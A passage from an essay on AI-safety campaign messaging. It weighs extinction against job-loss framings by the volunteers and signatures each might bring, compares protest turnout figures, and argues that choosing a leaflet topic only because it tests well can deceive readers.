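A trial that ended with the petition would show an effect of 6 percentage points for the jobs message and 1 point for the extinction message, and a campaigner would reasonably choose jobs. Over the following year, however, the extinction message would bring in more signatures and four times as many volunteers to run the campaign. Its lead in signatures depends on how many each volunteer collects. At 20 each, the jobs message would lead by 700 signatures to 500, and the two would draw level at about 33 each.

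The trials so far couldn't have detected such a difference. With about 290 readers per argument, as in the British trial, either message would be expected to produce less than one new volunteer. Distinguishing 5 volunteers per 10,000 readers from 20 per 10,000 would take roughly 8,700 readers per message, followed for months.

No published result shows that extinction has this advantage. The closest evidence is Roniger's fear article, which led more people to give the risk the highest possible rating, but people who are very worried may not volunteer their time. PauseAI can point to people like the software developer who went to its Brussels conference in February 2026 and has volunteered full time since March, but a group that campaigned mainly on jobs could probably find someone similar.

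The message may also matter less for commitment than the person who delivers it. The sociologist Doug McAdam compared applicants who took part in Freedom Summer, a dangerous 1964 civil rights campaign in Mississippi, with those who withdrew. Both groups believed strongly in the cause, but those who went were more likely to know other participants and to have been activists before. If AI campaigns work the same way, reading a text alone on a screen would rarely turn someone into an organiser, whichever harm the text describes, and the volunteers in the table would come mostly from friends' invitations.

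### A march is not a petition

Some people who favour messages about near harms say public behaviour already confirms the British ranking. They compare the February march in London, which drew about 300 people, with a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, which collected more than 1,800 signatures around the same time.

The march is a poor example of an extinction protest. *One year of PauseAI UK* describes it as a joint event with Pull The Plug, which focuses on AI's existing harms, and reports that the two groups attended "in equal numbers". According to PauseAI (2026), the official demand was that the heads of AI companies publicly support a pause, which people could want for many reasons.

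Signing also takes much less effort than marching. In Upper Merion, another Pennsylvania township, a petition against a data centre had more than 17,000 signatures, but only dozens of residents pleaded with the board before it voted, according to WHYY's *Upper Merion board denies hyperscale data center campus near King of Prussia*. If "dozens" means 50, there were 340 signatures for every person who spoke. The harm and the place were the same, so the gap comes from the difference between signing and speaking, along with practical limits such as the size of the room. It is far larger than the six-to-one gap between the small-town petition and the London march.

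A data centre is also a local problem with a local board to lobby, as in Zeewolde. And a campaign may win for reasons other than its petition. Near Conshohocken, also in Pennsylvania, opponents gathered more than 1,000 signatures and hundreds of people filled the hearing. The developer then withdrew because the landowner said no sale agreement had been finalised, as MONTCO.Today's *Organizers Celebrate Small Win in Fight Against Conshohocken Data Center* (2025) reports.

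Comparing marches with marches is fairer and gives no clear winner. PauseAI UK's November march, where people spoke of extinction, drew roughly 1,000 people according to ETV Bharat, the higher of the two counts. Two weeks later, Pull The Plug's march against present harms in the same city drew hundreds, according to LaPresse's *Londra, protesta contro l'IA* (2026). Focusing on present harms had no obvious advantage in turnout, even though Pull The Plug had more partners, with over 30 other organisations taking part, including Amnesty International UK and Extinction Rebellion.

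In Edinburgh, by contrast, 6,000 people marched against data centres, according to Lebanon24's *تمرّد على عمالقة التكنولوجيا*, which summarises a Guardian column. That is several times as many as at any of the London marches, but Scotland had 23 data centres planned or proposed, so many of the marchers may have faced one in their area. Turnout also varies a lot under a single framing. A San Francisco march in September 2026, where protesters chalked "Extinction is on the table" on the pavement, drew only dozens, according to Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026). About 400 people had marched in the city in July. None of these marches can substitute for a trial, because nobody assigned people or cities to a framing at random.

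### Honesty

Suppose a campaigner fears human extinction from AI and thinks the water used by data centres is a minor problem, but messages about water do better in trials. Should their leaflet be about water?

Such a leaflet could mislead readers even if every sentence in it were true. They will assume that the campaigner considers water a serious problem and is campaigning to solve it. If they would feel tricked on learning the real reason for the campaign, the campaigner has deceived them through what the leaflet emphasises.

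One defence is that people in politics normally appeal to what their listeners care about. A union leader who wants higher wages may tell an employer that better pay reduces staff turnover, and nobody calls that a lie. But the employer already knows what the union wants, while the leaflet's readers don't know what the campaigner wants unless the campaigner tells them.

A campaigner may also feel that a little deception is justified to prevent extinction, but people with other extreme beliefs can make the same argument, and some of them are wrong. Deception is also bad strategy if the campaign plans to recruit people over water and later ask them to believe something much stranger, because it will then need their trust.

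Trippenbach and colleagues recommend vivid stories of real harm "regardless of how common they may be". They explain that people judge how often something happens by how easily they can recall an example, so a memorable death can make such deaths seem more common than they are. A campaign that relies on this uses a known error in people's judgement. It could tell the same story honestly by also saying how rare such cases are, or that nobody knows.

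Honest campaigners don't always have to lead with extinction, though. Someone who thinks job loss is the greatest danger can lead with that, and someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% shouldn't write as if it were certain. A campaigner who considers both harms serious can honestly use test results to choose between them.

A more basic objection to choosing messages by how much they frighten people is that concern is useful only if it roughly matches the danger. If people already overestimate a harm, a message that worries them further makes them more mistaken, yet it would count as a success in a trial that scores messages by the rise in concern. People who are frightened but don't understand the risk may also support a useless law as readily as a good one.

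Researchers could measure understanding in the same trials by asking questions with right answers, such as what a proposed law would require. They could also show some participants a sound argument and others a faulty version of it. If both versions raise concern equally, the message works whether or not its reasoning is good, and a campaign for the opposite view could use the same technique.

Campaigners who try to help people understand the issue may get fewer signatures. In the petition experiments with chatbots, presenting facts about the issue was the least effective way to get people to sign, but it still gained about two-thirds as many signatures as the best strategy. A campaign could accept a loss of that size and still gain a great deal.

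Campaigners could just as easily measure how many signatures they would lose by being candid. They would show half of the readers of the water leaflet one more sentence, saying that the campaign's main worry is losing control of AI and that water is a smaller problem people can already see. If signatures hardly fell, the campaign would have no reason to leave the sentence out. A sharp fall would show how many people had been signing for a cause they didn't share.
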